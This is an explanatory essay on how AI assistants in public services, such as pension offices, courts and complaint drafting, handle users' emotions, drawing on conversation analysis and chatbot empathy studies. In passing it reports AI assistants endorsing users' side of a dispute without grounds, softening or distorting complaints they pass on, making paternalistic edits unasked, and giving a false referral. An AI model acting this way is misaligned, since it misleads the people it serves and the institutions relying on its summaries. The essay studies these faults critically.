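# How AI assistants should respond to users' emotional expressions without overstepping their role

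## What is an AI assistant's role between a person and an institution?

Courts, pension offices, banks, hospitals and local councils now use artificial intelligence (AI) to deal with the people who contact them, and many of those people use AI to contact them. In both cases, software handles words that people used to address directly to each other. A *mediating assistant* is an AI system that answers for an institution, carries a person's words to it, or helps a person address it. The *operator* is the organisation that deploys the assistant and sets its instructions.

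People who write to a pension office or a court have usually lost money, a relative or a case, and their distress shows in their writing. An assistant with a practical job to do therefore has to decide whether and how to respond to the emotion. The right response depends partly on the assistant's role between the person and the institution, because each role comes with its own instructions and interests.

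### Three positions

In the most familiar role, a chatbot or phone system answers for the institution. The British government launched one such chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in its app in May 2026. It uses official guidance to answer questions in everyday language and does not try to give advice, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The Alaska Court System has a chatbot for people settling a dead relative's estate, and its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists similar limits.

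The largest figures are for telephone calls. In the United States, automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month to the national number of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays public pensions and disability benefits, in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 300,000 a month the year before, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). These figures cover all kinds of automation, including a conversational chatbot that handles 74 frequent questions. For some of that year the agency counted automated responses instead of calls, so part of the rise may come from the counting method. The Social Security Administration (2026) gives a later, more reliable figure, reporting that its interactive voice system handles nearly 40 percent of calls.

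An assistant that answers the public for an institution follows the institution's instructions. It also serves users when they want something the institution is ready to give, which is often just a correct answer without a wait. Their interests diverge when the question is unusual or the user disputes something. *Social Security praises its new chatbot* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that John McGing, a former Social Security Administration employee, called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The bot repeated canned answers to generic questions until it glitched and transferred him to an agent. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied an Atlanta city chatbot for reporting potholes, rubbish and similar problems. One resident with a sidewalk problem wrote, "I had to say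 it was the street," because otherwise the chatbot would not open a case. That chatbot matched keywords, and a current language model would probably understand a sidewalk complaint, but the city would still decide what counts as a case.

Other assistants pass a person's words to an institution without replying to anyone. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most benefits, uses software to process about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day, according to its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. One tool looks for signs that the writer may be vulnerable, under themes such as financial hardship or suicide, and produces a daily list for trained staff, who can view the original scan. Another labels the remaining letters by subject, such as a change of address, so that they reach the right team. In medicine, AI scribes draft doctors'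 notes from consultations. At Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, 7,260 physicians used one in about 2.5 million patient encounters between October 2023 and December 2024, according to its *AI assists in medical visit note taking*. Software can also alter the sound of a caller's voice before staff hear it.

An assistant that passes a person's words to an institution takes its instructions from the institution or from the professional who uses it. The person usually gives it no instructions and may not know it is there. It helps the staff first, by sorting post for the DWP and reducing the time Kaiser's doctors spend on documentation. The letter-writer and the patient also benefit if what arrives is what they meant, but they can't easily check whether it is.

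When someone asks ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot to write a complaint, that person gives the instructions. Pensions Expert, a trade publication, tried this with an imaginary saver who had withdrawn a whole pension as a lump sum and later ran short of money. Within seconds, Copilot produced a formal letter that challenged the scheme's communications and asked the trustees to consider redress. The practice already seems to be common. *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) describes a sample of cases at the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Up to a third of the responses to the service's initial assessments appeared to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted. This figure is rough because the sample was small and a caseworker's impression determined which responses were counted.

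An AI assistant should serve the person using it, within any rules its developer has set. Some users benefit greatly. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026), a guide for public agencies, says these tools enable vulnerable people to put a complaint into words at all.

A single complaint can pass through all three kinds of assistant. One helps the customer draft it, another sorts it for the institution, and a chatbot sends the first reply. The later two have only the draft to work with, after the first assistant's additions and cuts.

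### One message and its parts

The following message to a pension office is invented, and it serves as the running example throughout:

> You took £340 from my pension two weeks after I buried my husband. I've rung four times. I'm furious and I want it back.

Its *facts* are what somebody could check: a deduction of £340, a funeral two weeks before it, and four phone calls. The *request*, four words at the end, is for the money back.

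The *judgment* is harder to point to because no single word states it. The writer thinks the pension office has done something wrong, and implies it by writing "You took" where a neutral writer might have written "there was a deduction", and by mentioning the deduction next to the funeral. The office may have done something wrong, or it may have been recovering an overpayment, as it had every right to do, at a dreadful moment. An assistant that has only the message cannot know which, and this is the part of the message on which it is easiest to say too much.

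Fury is the only emotion the writer names. Any reader could infer grief, but a reply about grief would address something the writer did not raise.

The *signs of urgency* are mostly in the facts. Four calls have not solved the problem. The money came out of a pension, which may be most of the writer's income, and a death in a household often disrupts its finances. It is unclear how long ago this happened, because the two weeks are the time from the funeral to the deduction, not to today. The message contains no *distress signal*, meaning a sign that the person may be in danger rather than only upset. A line about having no food in the house, or seeing no point in going on, would be one.

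### Empathy, and four things a reply can do

Designers often say that an assistant should respond to such a message "with empathy". Psychologists usually divide empathy into three parts. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) lists them as perspective taking (understanding what another person feels), experience sharing (feeling some of it oneself) and empathic concern (wanting to help, which leads to action). A human clerk with all three would understand why the deduction upsets the person, feel a little of that upset, and look up the account.

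Gueorguieva and colleagues cite scholars who object that, under these definitions, AI cannot truly empathise because it has no emotions. The objection matters less for a pension office's chatbot than for a companion, because the parts of empathy relevant to its job are visible in whether it understood the complaint and did anything about the £340. When Gueorguieva and colleagues had three language models answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, the models restated the person's situation in at least 97 percent of replies and validated the person's feelings in at least 90 percent. They also nearly always gave advice. But no model asked a question or offered to help in more than about 11 percent of replies. Those models are now old, and they had no account to look up. Still, the first useful thing a pension office can say is often a question, such as which month the deduction was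 made.

"Empathy" is thus too broad a term for deciding what a reply should contain. Four narrower terms do better.

| Response | What it does | As a reply to the pension message |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Shows briefly that the assistant has registered an emotion or its cause, without judging it or trying to change it | "You've rung four times about this £340, and you're furious." |
| Validation | Tells the person that the emotion, or the judgment behind it, is reasonable | "Anyone would be furious about this." |
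| Soothing | Uses wording meant to reduce the intensity of the emotion | "Please try not to worry, we'll get through this together." |
| Reframing | Offers a different interpretation of the situation that caused the emotion | "This was probably an automatic adjustment and nothing personal." |

Acknowledgment commits the assistant to less than other responses do. The sample reply contains only what was already in the user's message, and the user can correct it if it is wrong.

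An assistant can validate a person's feelings ("Anyone would be furious") or, more strongly, their side of the dispute ("You're right, we should never have taken it"). Coming from a pension office's own chatbot, the stronger form sounds like an admission. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in 8,930 replies by GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Replies that told people their feelings were understandable also tended to comfort them, so the paper groups both behaviors under "Soothe". Agreeing with people about what had caused the trouble, or about who was in the wrong, fell into a separate group, "Endorse". The correlation between the groups was close to zero (0.04), so how comforting a reply is tells us almost nothing about whether it also takes the person's side on the facts. Readers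 often miss endorsements. Untrained raters caught only 60 percent of those on which two clinically trained raters agreed.

Soothing and reframing can both calm a person, but reframing does so by changing how they interpret their situation. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), participants read AI-written reframings of their own situations. Afterwards they rated their emotions 1.39 points less intense on a ten-point scale, and three-quarters reported some decrease. Their positive feelings barely changed. This is a good result for someone brooding over a personal setback, but less clearly good for someone in a dispute. A pensioner who accepts an assistant's suggestion that a deduction was "nothing personal" has changed their mind about what happened, and the assistant may have been guessing. If it guessed wrong, the pensioner may drop a valid claim.

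### Two ways to overstep, and the opposite failure

*Paternalism* is acting on or for a person for their own supposed good, without their agreement or against their wishes. Philosophers dispute its exact conditions, including whether it must limit the person's freedom. A chatbot is being paternalistic when it answers the pension message with a paragraph on bereavement and a link to counselling, and only then addresses the £340. So is a drafting assistant that removes "I'm furious" unasked because it assumes calm letters get better results. That assumption may well be correct, but the edit is still paternalistic because nobody consulted the writer. If the writer had asked for a calmer letter, the same edit would be ordinary good service.

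*Distortion* is a change to the facts, the request, the judgment or the force of what a user said, whether in a reply or in a version passed on. It can happen without any motive, kind or otherwise. Suppose a summariser reduces the pension message to "Customer enquires about deduction following bereavement." Every word is defensible, but the summary leaves out the four calls and the customer's anger, and turns a demand into an enquiry.

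AI assistants can also distort a message by exaggerating it. Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint* warns residents that AI may exaggerate an issue or remove their personal voice. Barnet Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint* adds that it can mask people's vulnerabilities and that genuine concerns are sometimes lost. Both councils are describing complaints they receive, and neither gives figures. Barnet also offers residents prompts to paste into an AI tool, including one that asks it to keep the writer's tone and another that asks for "a clear, polite complaint". An assistant that followed the second prompt with the pension message would very likely remove the fury, which the writer hadn't quite meant to ask for.

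An assistant can avoid both faults by ignoring emotion, which is sometimes the right choice. Zhou and colleagues concluded from their work in Atlanta that designers should connect city chatbots to residents' communities instead of making the chatbots warmer through empathy or humour. An assistant that found and returned the £340 without mentioning anyone's feelings would be better than a sympathetic one that did neither.

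But emotion can carry information that the institution needs. PublicTechnology's *DWP targets use of digital in identifying and supporting customer needs* (2025) reports that the DWP's most senior official expects AI to detect a need for support from how people write as well as from what they write. Harris warns that a rigid automated system in a financial firm might instead filter out complex cases or miss signs of vulnerability. The pension message would be easy to miss because it mentions no hardship or danger. A system that sorts by subject could file it under "deductions" with many others. A clerk would probably notice that the writer was recently widowed and has rung four times without success, and would prioritise the message.

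## How do people in comparable jobs respond to emotion?

Clerks, call-takers and interpreters have long dealt with angry and grieving people, and researchers have recorded many of the conversations. Much of this research uses conversation analysis, in which researchers go through recorded talk turn by turn, including the pauses. A silence or a repeated complaint can show that a reply has failed. The method's weakness is that researchers study a few calls closely and seldom count anything.

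### Telling a trouble and asking for a service

Jefferson and Lee (1981), in *The rejection of advice*, distinguished two kinds of conversation about a problem. In a *troubles-telling*, one person describes a bad experience and the other attends to that person and what they went through. In a *service encounter*, both attend to the problem and how to solve it. People telling a trouble often reject advice, even when it is sensible. Jefferson and Lee's explanation is that advice turns the listener into an adviser and the teller into someone receiving instruction, and moves the talk on to the problem before the teller has finished with the experience.

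A phone call between two American friends shows this happening. Holmes, Toerien and Jackson (2017) analysed it line by line in *The interactional bind of "Just [do X]"*. Katharine had just received her law school entrance test score and called it very bad. Jenny asked whether Dave had his score yet. He was not taking the test until December, so Jenny asked whether Katharine would take it again. Katharine said no, and Jenny asked why not.

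Katharine then tried to return to how she felt. She said, laughing, that she had stopped crying. Jenny asked if she had been crying, and Katharine said she had been hysterical. After a short silence, Katharine asked if Jenny knew how much she had put into the test, and Jenny didn't reply to that either. Katharine said she felt better now and probably wouldn't go to law school, at least for the moment. Jenny checked that she was serious, then asked why she didn't try the test again. Katharine doubted she could put herself through it a second time. Jenny told her to "just study differently this time".

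Jenny had passed over several openings to respond to Katharine's disappointment, and Katharine resisted each suggestion, though retaking the test may well have been a good idea. Holmes and colleagues argue that the word "just" made things worse by presenting the solution as easy. Accepting the advice would have implied that Katharine's trouble was small and that she should have managed it herself. Shaw and Hepburn (2013), in *Managing the moral implications of advice in informal interaction*, found a similar difficulty in calls between mothers and their young adult daughters, where receiving advice implied knowing less and perhaps being at fault.

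The speakers Jefferson and Lee studied are friends and relatives, and Jefferson's wider research on troubles also drew on ordinary conversation. Someone who writes to a pension office, by contrast, expects it to solve a problem. The office can more easily make the opposite mistake of treating a request for service as an invitation to talk about feelings. If Jefferson and Lee are right that misplaced advice causes trouble, misplaced sympathy should cause the same kind, because the person has to get past it to return to their question about money.

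The pension message is mainly a request for service, since it ends with "I want it back". But the writer is also sharing a trouble, because they didn't need to mention the funeral to identify the deduction. Messages that do both are common at real front desks. *'I don't know how to explain this'*, a study of British doctors' surgeries, found that patients came to the receptionist to get something done but also talked about their troubles, which could derail the conversation. The receptionists paid some attention to patients' feelings, but the pressure to finish the task quickly often took priority.

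### Emotion in emergency calls

Katharine used "hysterical" to mean very upset, but emergency call-takers use the word more narrowly. In *Observations on the display and management of emotion in naturally occurring activities*, Whalen and Zimmerman (1998) studied calls to 911, the American emergency number. They found that callers count as hysterical when they cannot cooperate in the task at hand, as defined by whoever is responsible for it. Sobbing that might pass as ordinary grief at a funeral matters in a 911 call because it stops the call-taker from getting an address.

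Emergency call-takers follow quite a rigid routine. For *Emotion labor at 911*, Tracy and Tracy (1998) spent about 100 hours in an emergency centre that handled an average of 3,087 calls a day. In a typical call, the call-taker checks the location, asks what has happened, enters it in a partly coded form and sends it to the police, fire or ambulance dispatcher. In *Rudeness at 911*, the same researchers explain that call-takers learn to be calm, courteous and directed with hysterical or angry callers because that manner gets the information out of them.

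That second study examines calls where the manner broke down. In one, a man rang for the second time on a busy Saturday night to ask why the police were taking so long, and the call turned into a heated dispute. In another, the call-taker swore at a woman who wanted the police to visit her friend again after a sexual assault, and hung up. Such calls were rare. Earlier research by Karen Tracy at the same centre attributed more routine friction to mismatched expectations, with one side treating the call as customer service and the other as public service.

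The pension writer is furious, but she is not hysterical by Whalen and Zimmerman's definition. In three sentences she has given the amount, the timing, the history and what she wants. Her anger has not stopped her from giving the office any facts, so the emergency call-taker's reason for calming people down does not apply to her.

A pension office shouldn't ignore a person's anger just because a 911 call-taker can say little about a caller's fear. The call-taker is usually sending someone to help within minutes. The office may need weeks to trace a deduction, and for much of that time its replies are all the person gets.

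### What "of course" did in a complaint call

Complaint lines are a closer match. For *Why affiliation matters*, Benwell, Erofeeva and Rhys (2023) collected 95 calls to complaints departments in the UK's National Health Service and examined two in detail.

In the first, a woman with a broken toe complained that a fracture clinic had refused her a follow-up appointment. She mentioned the pain nine times, the back-and-forth between departments six times, and a rude member of staff four times. When the call handler answered one of these complaints with "okay", the woman kept justifying herself, saying that it was only a toe but it was causing her real difficulty. The handler then said "of course" and added that the clinic was there to deal with such injuries. The woman agreed and stopped arguing, and the handler moved on to the referral letter. When the woman later brought up the rude employee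 again, the handler agreed that the emergency department's advice had been confusing but avoided saying whether anyone had been rude.

The second caller had a urinary catheter after a minor operation and needed a test before it could be removed. At first he only wanted the test sooner. The handler responded to his account with "mhmm" or silence, and after each silence the man added something: the test was two months away, the wait was affecting his daily life, and he had not seen a doctor. The handler responded to the last point by finding out which doctor he was under. When the man said it was frightening, the handler explained what specialist nurses do. By the end of the call, the man was hinting at clinical negligence.

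Benwell and colleagues conclude that both callers mainly wanted the handler to recognise that their complaints were reasonable, and that sympathy alone might not have conveyed this. They note that responding to "it's frightening" by acknowledging the fear but not the seriousness of the concern could well seem patronising.

We can't tell from two calls how much difference the words "of course" made. The first handler also moved on to practical help, and a man facing two months with a catheter had other reasons to be angry besides the wording of the replies. Still, the researchers saw the same sequence of silence, repetition and escalation across the larger collection, so the second call was probably not a one-off.

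The finding also complicates the case for bare acknowledgment, because "Mhmm" failed, and it only acknowledges that somebody has spoken. "Of course" is mildly validating. It conveys that a broken toe is worth complaining about, without agreeing that the clinic's employee behaved badly. For the pension message, the equivalent might be "£340 is a lot to lose from a pension, and you've already rung four times." Before anyone has looked at the account, an assistant can say this but not "We should never have taken it."

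People are also careful about how they name each other's feelings. *An Interactional Account of Empathy in Human-Machine Communication* (Concannon, Roberts and Tomalin, 2023) reviews a call to a child protection helpline in which the officer told the caller, "you sound as though you're very upset". "You sound" makes clear that the officer is going by the caller's voice. "You said you felt angry" is safer still, because it only repeats what the person has disclosed. An assistant replying to the pension message can use "furious", which is the writer's own word, but "heartbroken" would be a guess.

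### The interpreter, the advocate and the clerk

Call handlers respond directly to the person who is upset, but other workers pass that person's words to somebody else and follow different rules. Concannon and colleagues cite research in which dispute resolution professionals played down the emotional parts of a party's story when they paraphrased it, to help the parties settle, but interpreters are not allowed to do this.

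*National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) was published by the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, an American professional body. Under these standards, interpreters should convey everything that is said, including remarks that seem rude or irrelevant, without adding or substituting anything, and should keep the speaker's register, style and tone. An interpreter who thinks a patient will not understand a medical term may ask the doctor to rephrase it, but may not quietly replace it with an easier one.

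The rule is strict because neither party can check the interpreter's work, since each understands only half of the conversation, and the interpreter cannot know which detail the doctor will need. An interpreter translating the pension message under this rule would have to keep "You took" as an accusation and could not change "I'm furious" to "I'm concerned". Software that softens an angry caller's voice breaks the part of the rule about tone, even if it preserves every word.

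The standards do allow interpreters to speak in their own voice to protect someone from serious harm, for instance when a doctor has overlooked a patient's dangerous allergy. But they have to make clear to everyone present that they are speaking for themselves, so that the doctor can tell the interpreter's warning from the patient's words.

An advocate who helps a pensioner pursue a complaint takes the pensioner's side, but may suggest changes to the wording, such as opening with the four unanswered calls and leaving out the fury. The pensioner decides whether to accept them. A front-desk clerk works for the office and has no duty to press the complaint or repeat its angry tone. The clerk must record it correctly, deal with it under the office's rules and be civil.

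Many assistants do work that resembles one of these jobs, and they can go wrong by following the rules of another. An AI tool that drafts a complaint for a pensioner is doing an advocate's work, so it may propose a calmer version, which the pensioner can refuse. A tool that summarises the complaint for the pension office should behave like an interpreter and not tone it down, because the pensioner has no chance to refuse the change.

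### Care, exchange and what people expect

A clerk can politely say nothing about a customer's bereavement, but a friend who says nothing has let the person down. In 1979, the psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills proposed an explanation for such differences. In a *communal* relationship, such as friendship or family, people help each other because the other person needs it. In an *exchange* relationship, such as business between strangers, they give a benefit in return for a comparable one. In one of their experiments, men did a favour for a woman who promptly repaid it. They liked her more for repaying it if they expected an exchange relationship with her, and less if they had reason to hope for a communal one.

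A pension office fits neither type very well. A pension is partly a return on years of contributions, which looks like exchange, but the office also has power over the writer's income, and she cannot go elsewhere. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme that can better describe such mixed cases. It describes each type of relationship by how strongly people expect it to involve care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. In the earlier work it builds on, a representative sample of Americans expected a great deal of care between siblings and little transaction or hierarchy. Ratings of this kind predicted how other people would judge particular acts. For example, failing to meet someone's emotional needs seemed worse in relationships where people expected more care, such as friendship.

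Reinecke and colleagues think ethical rules for AI should take these differences into account. Respect for privacy, for example, might require different things of an AI therapist and an AI work assistant. By the same reasoning, a pension office's chatbot should be judged by the standards of a pension office, even if a warmer manner might suit a companion app.

The paper does not claim that people already see it this way. It proposes surveys to find out, and gives reasons why human norms might not carry over. Care between people is usually mutual, but the paper assumes that AI systems have no needs for a user to meet. The relationship also involves a third party, the company that made or deployed the system. This second difference is serious in a dispute about money, because the friendly assistant represents the other side. Experiments on customers' relationship expectations can settle only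 part of the question, since people may find a norm natural and still be worse off under it.

### When the worker is software

Some norms in these jobs exist to protect the worker. Sociologists since Arlie Hochschild have used *emotional labour* to mean managing one's feelings to produce a display that an employer pays for. This work can wear people out. Tracy and Tracy cite a study of healthcare workers in which those who felt concern for patients were less likely to burn out than those who took on the patients' feelings or felt nothing. At the emergency centre, the desks were close enough for call-takers to talk to each other between calls.

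An AI assistant has no colleagues to share the strain with, but it does not tire. It can answer the fortieth furious message of the day as patiently as the first, so fatigue can't excuse a curt reply. Without colleagues, it lacks an informal way to report recurring problems. A clerk who has heard from three widows about the same deduction might mention it over lunch, and somebody might then look into it. The operator has to build a way for a chatbot to report such problems.

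A clerk with a queue of people waiting has to keep expressions of sympathy short. A chatbot doesn't tire or have a queue to get through, so it can easily add a paragraph of sympathy to every reply, and the models that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested rarely left it out. If brevity is worth having, designers have to impose it.

People often show that they understand a loss by mentioning one of their own. Concannon and colleagues warn that this can sound competitive if it goes into too much detail, and insincere if the speaker has no first-hand experience. A chatbot never has first-hand experience, so it would be untrue for it to say "I know how hard it is to lose a husband." It can still say "you buried your husband two weeks before this," because that doesn't require having lost someone.

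An assistant also has no professional licence to lose. This matters less for routine replies than for discretion, since the 911 call-takers were civilians trained by the police department. The interpreter is free to interrupt a consultation because they are trained and are a person whom others can question afterwards. When an assistant steps outside its role, the operator has to answer for it, so the operator should decide in advance when it may do so. The assistant should also step out openly, as the interpreter does, by adding a note to the person's words without changing them.

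Timing also differs. The handler in the broken-toe call said "of course" while the caller was still speaking. A voice assistant might manage that, but a text chatbot gets the whole message at once and replies once. So any recognition has to go near the start of the reply, before the questions begin to sound like the catheter call.

The norms that still apply to a chatbot don't depend on the worker's feelings, because they exist to help the caller. People still need to know that the office has taken their complaint seriously, and they need it to get on with the task. A chatbot could reply to the pension message with "£340 is a lot to lose from a pension, and you've already rung four times. Which month's payment was it taken from?" This reply doesn't claim to share her grief or admit a fault that nobody has investigated. If the case then goes to a member of staff, the note should still include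 the four calls and the word "furious".

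## Do users want a service chatbot to acknowledge their feelings?

The woman with the broken toe stopped arguing when a complaint handler said "of course", but the handler was a person, and customers may take the same words differently from a chatbot. In some experiments, customers thought less of a chatbot that responded to their feelings, while in others they were more satisfied with it and less abusive towards it.

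Few of these chatbots simply acknowledged the customer's feelings. Some claimed to share the customer's frustration, some were cheerful, and some apologised. Researchers tend to call all of this "empathy" or "emotional expression", so a finding about empathy may not apply to plain acknowledgment.

### "I share your frustration"

Much of the case against empathic chatbots rests on *Bots with Empathy*, a paper by Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang in *MIS Quarterly*. They ran three experiments on how customers react when a chatbot acknowledges and mirrors their negative emotions. Some of the conversations used a live chatbot built on a large language model. The University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* gives "I share your frustration" as an example. According to *دراسة*, a short report by Syria's state news agency, SANA, the chatbots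 had made service errors, and the researchers compared empathic replies with neutral ones.

The empathic replies often lowered customers' ratings of the service and their satisfaction with it. Customers were uncomfortable with the idea that a machine could recognise their emotions and respond to them, and this discomfort made the chatbot seem less competent.

Han, Yin and Zhang explain this as *reactance*, the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their control or cross their boundaries. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea in 1966 to explain why people often want a freedom more when they lose it or expect to lose it. It applies most obviously to chatbots that tell people what to do. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) examines reactance to chatbots that give feedback to help people change their behaviour. It describes a trade-off for designers,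 who want feedback that people don't resist but that is also surprising and engaging.

When a service chatbot says "I share your frustration" to a customer who came to talk about a refund, it shifts the conversation from the refund to the customer. If this provokes reactance, it probably does so by crossing a boundary, since the chatbot hasn't ordered the customer to do anything.

The University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) reports that empathy still helped when it came from a human employee. One possible reason for the difference is that an employee who says "I share your frustration" may be telling the truth, while a chatbot has no frustration to share. A customer who notices this may wonder what else the chatbot has got wrong, which would explain why it seemed less competent. Yin's own explanation is that "empathy from a chatbot can feel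 intrusive and undermine trust."

These explanations imply different designs. If people object to the false claim of shared feeling, a chatbot can avoid the problem by mentioning the frustration without claiming to share it. If they dislike having a machine recognise their emotions at all, even "you're furious" is risky. The chatbots in the experiments both recognised the emotion and echoed it, so the overall result fits either explanation. The university's accounts also give no effect sizes, so an operator can't tell from them whether empathy reduced goodwill towards the chatbots slightly or substantially.

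### Would people get used to it?

The same researchers had earlier found a similar pattern with cheerfulness. In *Bots with Feelings*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022) proposed that a chatbot's cheerfulness may lift customers' moods, but may also put them off because they don't expect it from a machine. Three laboratory experiments, the first with 155 participants, supported this account. Cheerfulness helped less when it came from a chatbot than from a human employee, because it clashed more with what customers expected.

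Customers' reactions also depended on whether they wanted a communal or an exchange relationship with the service agent. Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) concludes that customers appreciate emotive AI only if they expect it.

*Bots with Feelings* came out within days of ChatGPT's launch, when few people had used a chatbot that could write fluently. Later research suggests that experience with AI doesn't make people much more receptive, so surprise may not have been the main problem. *When customers know it's AI*, an experiment on how companies recover from service failures, found that people saw simulated empathy as inauthentic when they knew it came from AI, and that participants more familiar with generative AI were more critical. Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) describes experiments on emotional support in which people who used AI often were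 no more inclined than others to choose empathy from it.

Perhaps experienced users are no longer surprised by a sympathetic chatbot but know how little effort its sympathy takes. If so, operators can't expect the objection to disappear with time. *When customers know it's AI* recommends that operators present AI systems clearly as assistants, not as substitutes for people when someone needs real emotional care.

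### Condolences from a court

Early versions of AVA, the Alaska Court System's chatbot for people dealing with a dead relative's estate, offered condolences. The court's managers wanted AVA to do roughly what court staff do on a family law helpline. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) quotes Aubrie Souza, a National Center for State Courts consultant on the project, who recalled testers being "tired of everybody in my life telling me that they're sorry for my loss". The team removed most of the condolences.

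The testers were complaining about repeated expressions of sympathy, mostly from people in their lives, so this doesn't look much like reactance. Souza concluded that they did not need another condolence from a chatbot.

The condolences also didn't show whether AVA had understood the question, because "I'm sorry for your loss" fits almost everyone who asks about a relative's estate. A reply that begins "To transfer your mother's car into your name" shows that the system has registered both the death and the request, and it gets the user closer to the right form.

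Souza's account is limited evidence. The report does not give the number of testers, and "everyone said" is a recollection rather than a count. AVA also had more serious faults. When asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, though the state has none. People might be more tolerant of condolences from a chatbot that reliably answered their questions.

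The woman who wrote about her pension, though, chose to mention the funeral. A reply that left it out might suggest that nobody had read her message, which is a different failing from offering a stranger standard condolences. It is enough to say "The deduction came two weeks after your husband's funeral" and address the money in the same sentence.

### Naming the right emotion

Other experiments support acknowledgment. *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service* (Septianto, 2026) describes one in which an artificial service agent told some customers, "I understand you are feeling angry", and others, "I understand you are feeling bad." Customers were more satisfied, and thought the agent had more emotional competence, when it named their anger.

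This seems to contradict *Bots with Empathy*, because if people dislike having a machine recognise their emotions, more exact recognition should annoy them more. SANA's report of *Bots with Empathy* gives "I understand your frustration" as an example of a phrase that can backfire, which is very close to what Septianto's robot said. The wording may therefore not explain the difference, even though "I understand" is a weaker claim than "I share".

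The two results are compatible because the studies compared different things. In Septianto's comparison, both versions of the robot mentioned the customer's feelings, so it shows only that a precise acknowledgment ("angry") beats a vague one ("bad"). Han, Yin and Zhang compared empathy with neutral replies. A neutral reply could have been better than both of the robot's acknowledgments.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people with the same problem one of three replies. The first would only deal with the problem, the second would also repeat the emotion the customer had named, and the third would claim to share that emotion. If the second reply did as well as the first, designers could conclude that claiming to share the emotion causes the trouble. If the second did badly too, they should leave emotions out and show in other ways that the system has understood.

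Naming a specific emotion is riskier when the assistant has to guess it than when the user has stated it, as in the pension message. A robot that told a frightened customer "I understand you are feeling angry" would be wrong, and might well do worse than one that said "I understand you are feeling bad".

### When an empathic machine calms people down

*No Hard Feelings* most directly challenges *Bots with Empathy*. Participants talked to a voice assistant to resolve a service problem, and the researchers varied whether the assistant was empathic and whether the interaction failed. Empathy raised satisfaction and reduced verbal aggression, and both effects were larger when the interaction failed. The researchers also analyzed participants' words and tone of voice during failures and found more relief and positive feeling when the assistant was empathic.

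Customers can become more polite because they feel understood or because they have given up. Satisfaction also rose, so it is less likely that they had given up.

The proposed explanation is that people saw the empathic assistant as having more of a mind, which gave them a stronger sense that somebody was there. Han, Yin and Zhang also think customers were responding to the idea of a machine with a humanlike ability, but the customers in their experiments disliked it. It is not clear why participants in the two sets of experiments reacted in opposite ways.

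Speech may be part of the explanation. After a person has complained, a flat voice that carries on as if nothing has happened can sound rude in a way that a plain written sentence does not. If so, the voice assistant's empathy may have made up for a coldness that a text chatbot wouldn't have conveyed. An operator would be unwise to reuse a script in a chat window just because it worked on the phone.

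Empathy also helped in a study of workplace anger covered by UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger*. More than 1,200 people described something that had made them angry, and an empathetic chatbot reduced their anger more than one that did not acknowledge their feelings. Their anger was real, which is an advantage over experiments that ask people to imagine being annoyed. The review also reports that people's suspicion of support they know comes from AI weakened when the chatbot acknowledged their feelings.

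But those people had a different purpose from someone contacting a pension office. They were describing their anger to a chatbot whose job was to help with it. In Jefferson and Lee's terms, they were telling a trouble and the chatbot was attending to it. That chatbot had not caused their anger and did not represent whoever had. The pension office's chatbot represents the organisation that caused the anger, so a widow might reasonably be suspicious if it tried to calm her before it looked at her account. Whether she became less angry would also be a poor measure of success, because she asked for £340.

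### Who made the mistake?

Before writing *Bots with Empathy*, Han, Yin and Zhang proposed in *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (2022) that the effect of empathy depends on whether it concerns a customer's bad experience with a product or service or a failure by the chatbot itself. Suppose a hotel guest tells a chatbot there is no hot water. Sympathy about the cold shower should make the chatbot seem warmer without changing how competent it seems, so the guest should rate the service higher. If the chatbot then misreads the room number twice and sympathises about that, it should seem less competent and no warmer, so the guest should rate the service lower. Their laboratory experiments gave what they call suggestive evidence for both predictions.

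This would help explain the later results. If SANA is right that the chatbots in *Bots with Empathy* had made errors, those customers were receiving sympathy from the system that had just failed them.

People seem to prefer an explanation when the chatbot is at fault. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 online workers to compare pairs of chatbot responses, each with an error, an apology and a resolution. The errors were biased answers, fabrications and ordinary factual mistakes. The apologies were routine, empathic or explanatory. Participants generally preferred the explanatory ones, though preferences varied by context and person. SANA's report of *Bots with Empathy* similarly recommends a clear, direct reply, such as an apology or a simple explanation.

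When a chatbot makes a mistake, an explanation gives the customer something to check. If a pension chatbot looks up the wrong month, it can say, "I searched May's payment, but the deduction was in June," and the customer can confirm that June is right. If it says instead, "I understand how frustrating my mistake must be," she is left wondering whether it will make another.

*No Hard Feelings* does not fit this pattern, because empathy helped more when the interaction with the assistant failed. So the rule that a chatbot should never sympathise about its own mistakes is probably too strong, at least in spoken interactions. It is safer to conclude that sympathy shouldn't replace saying what went wrong.

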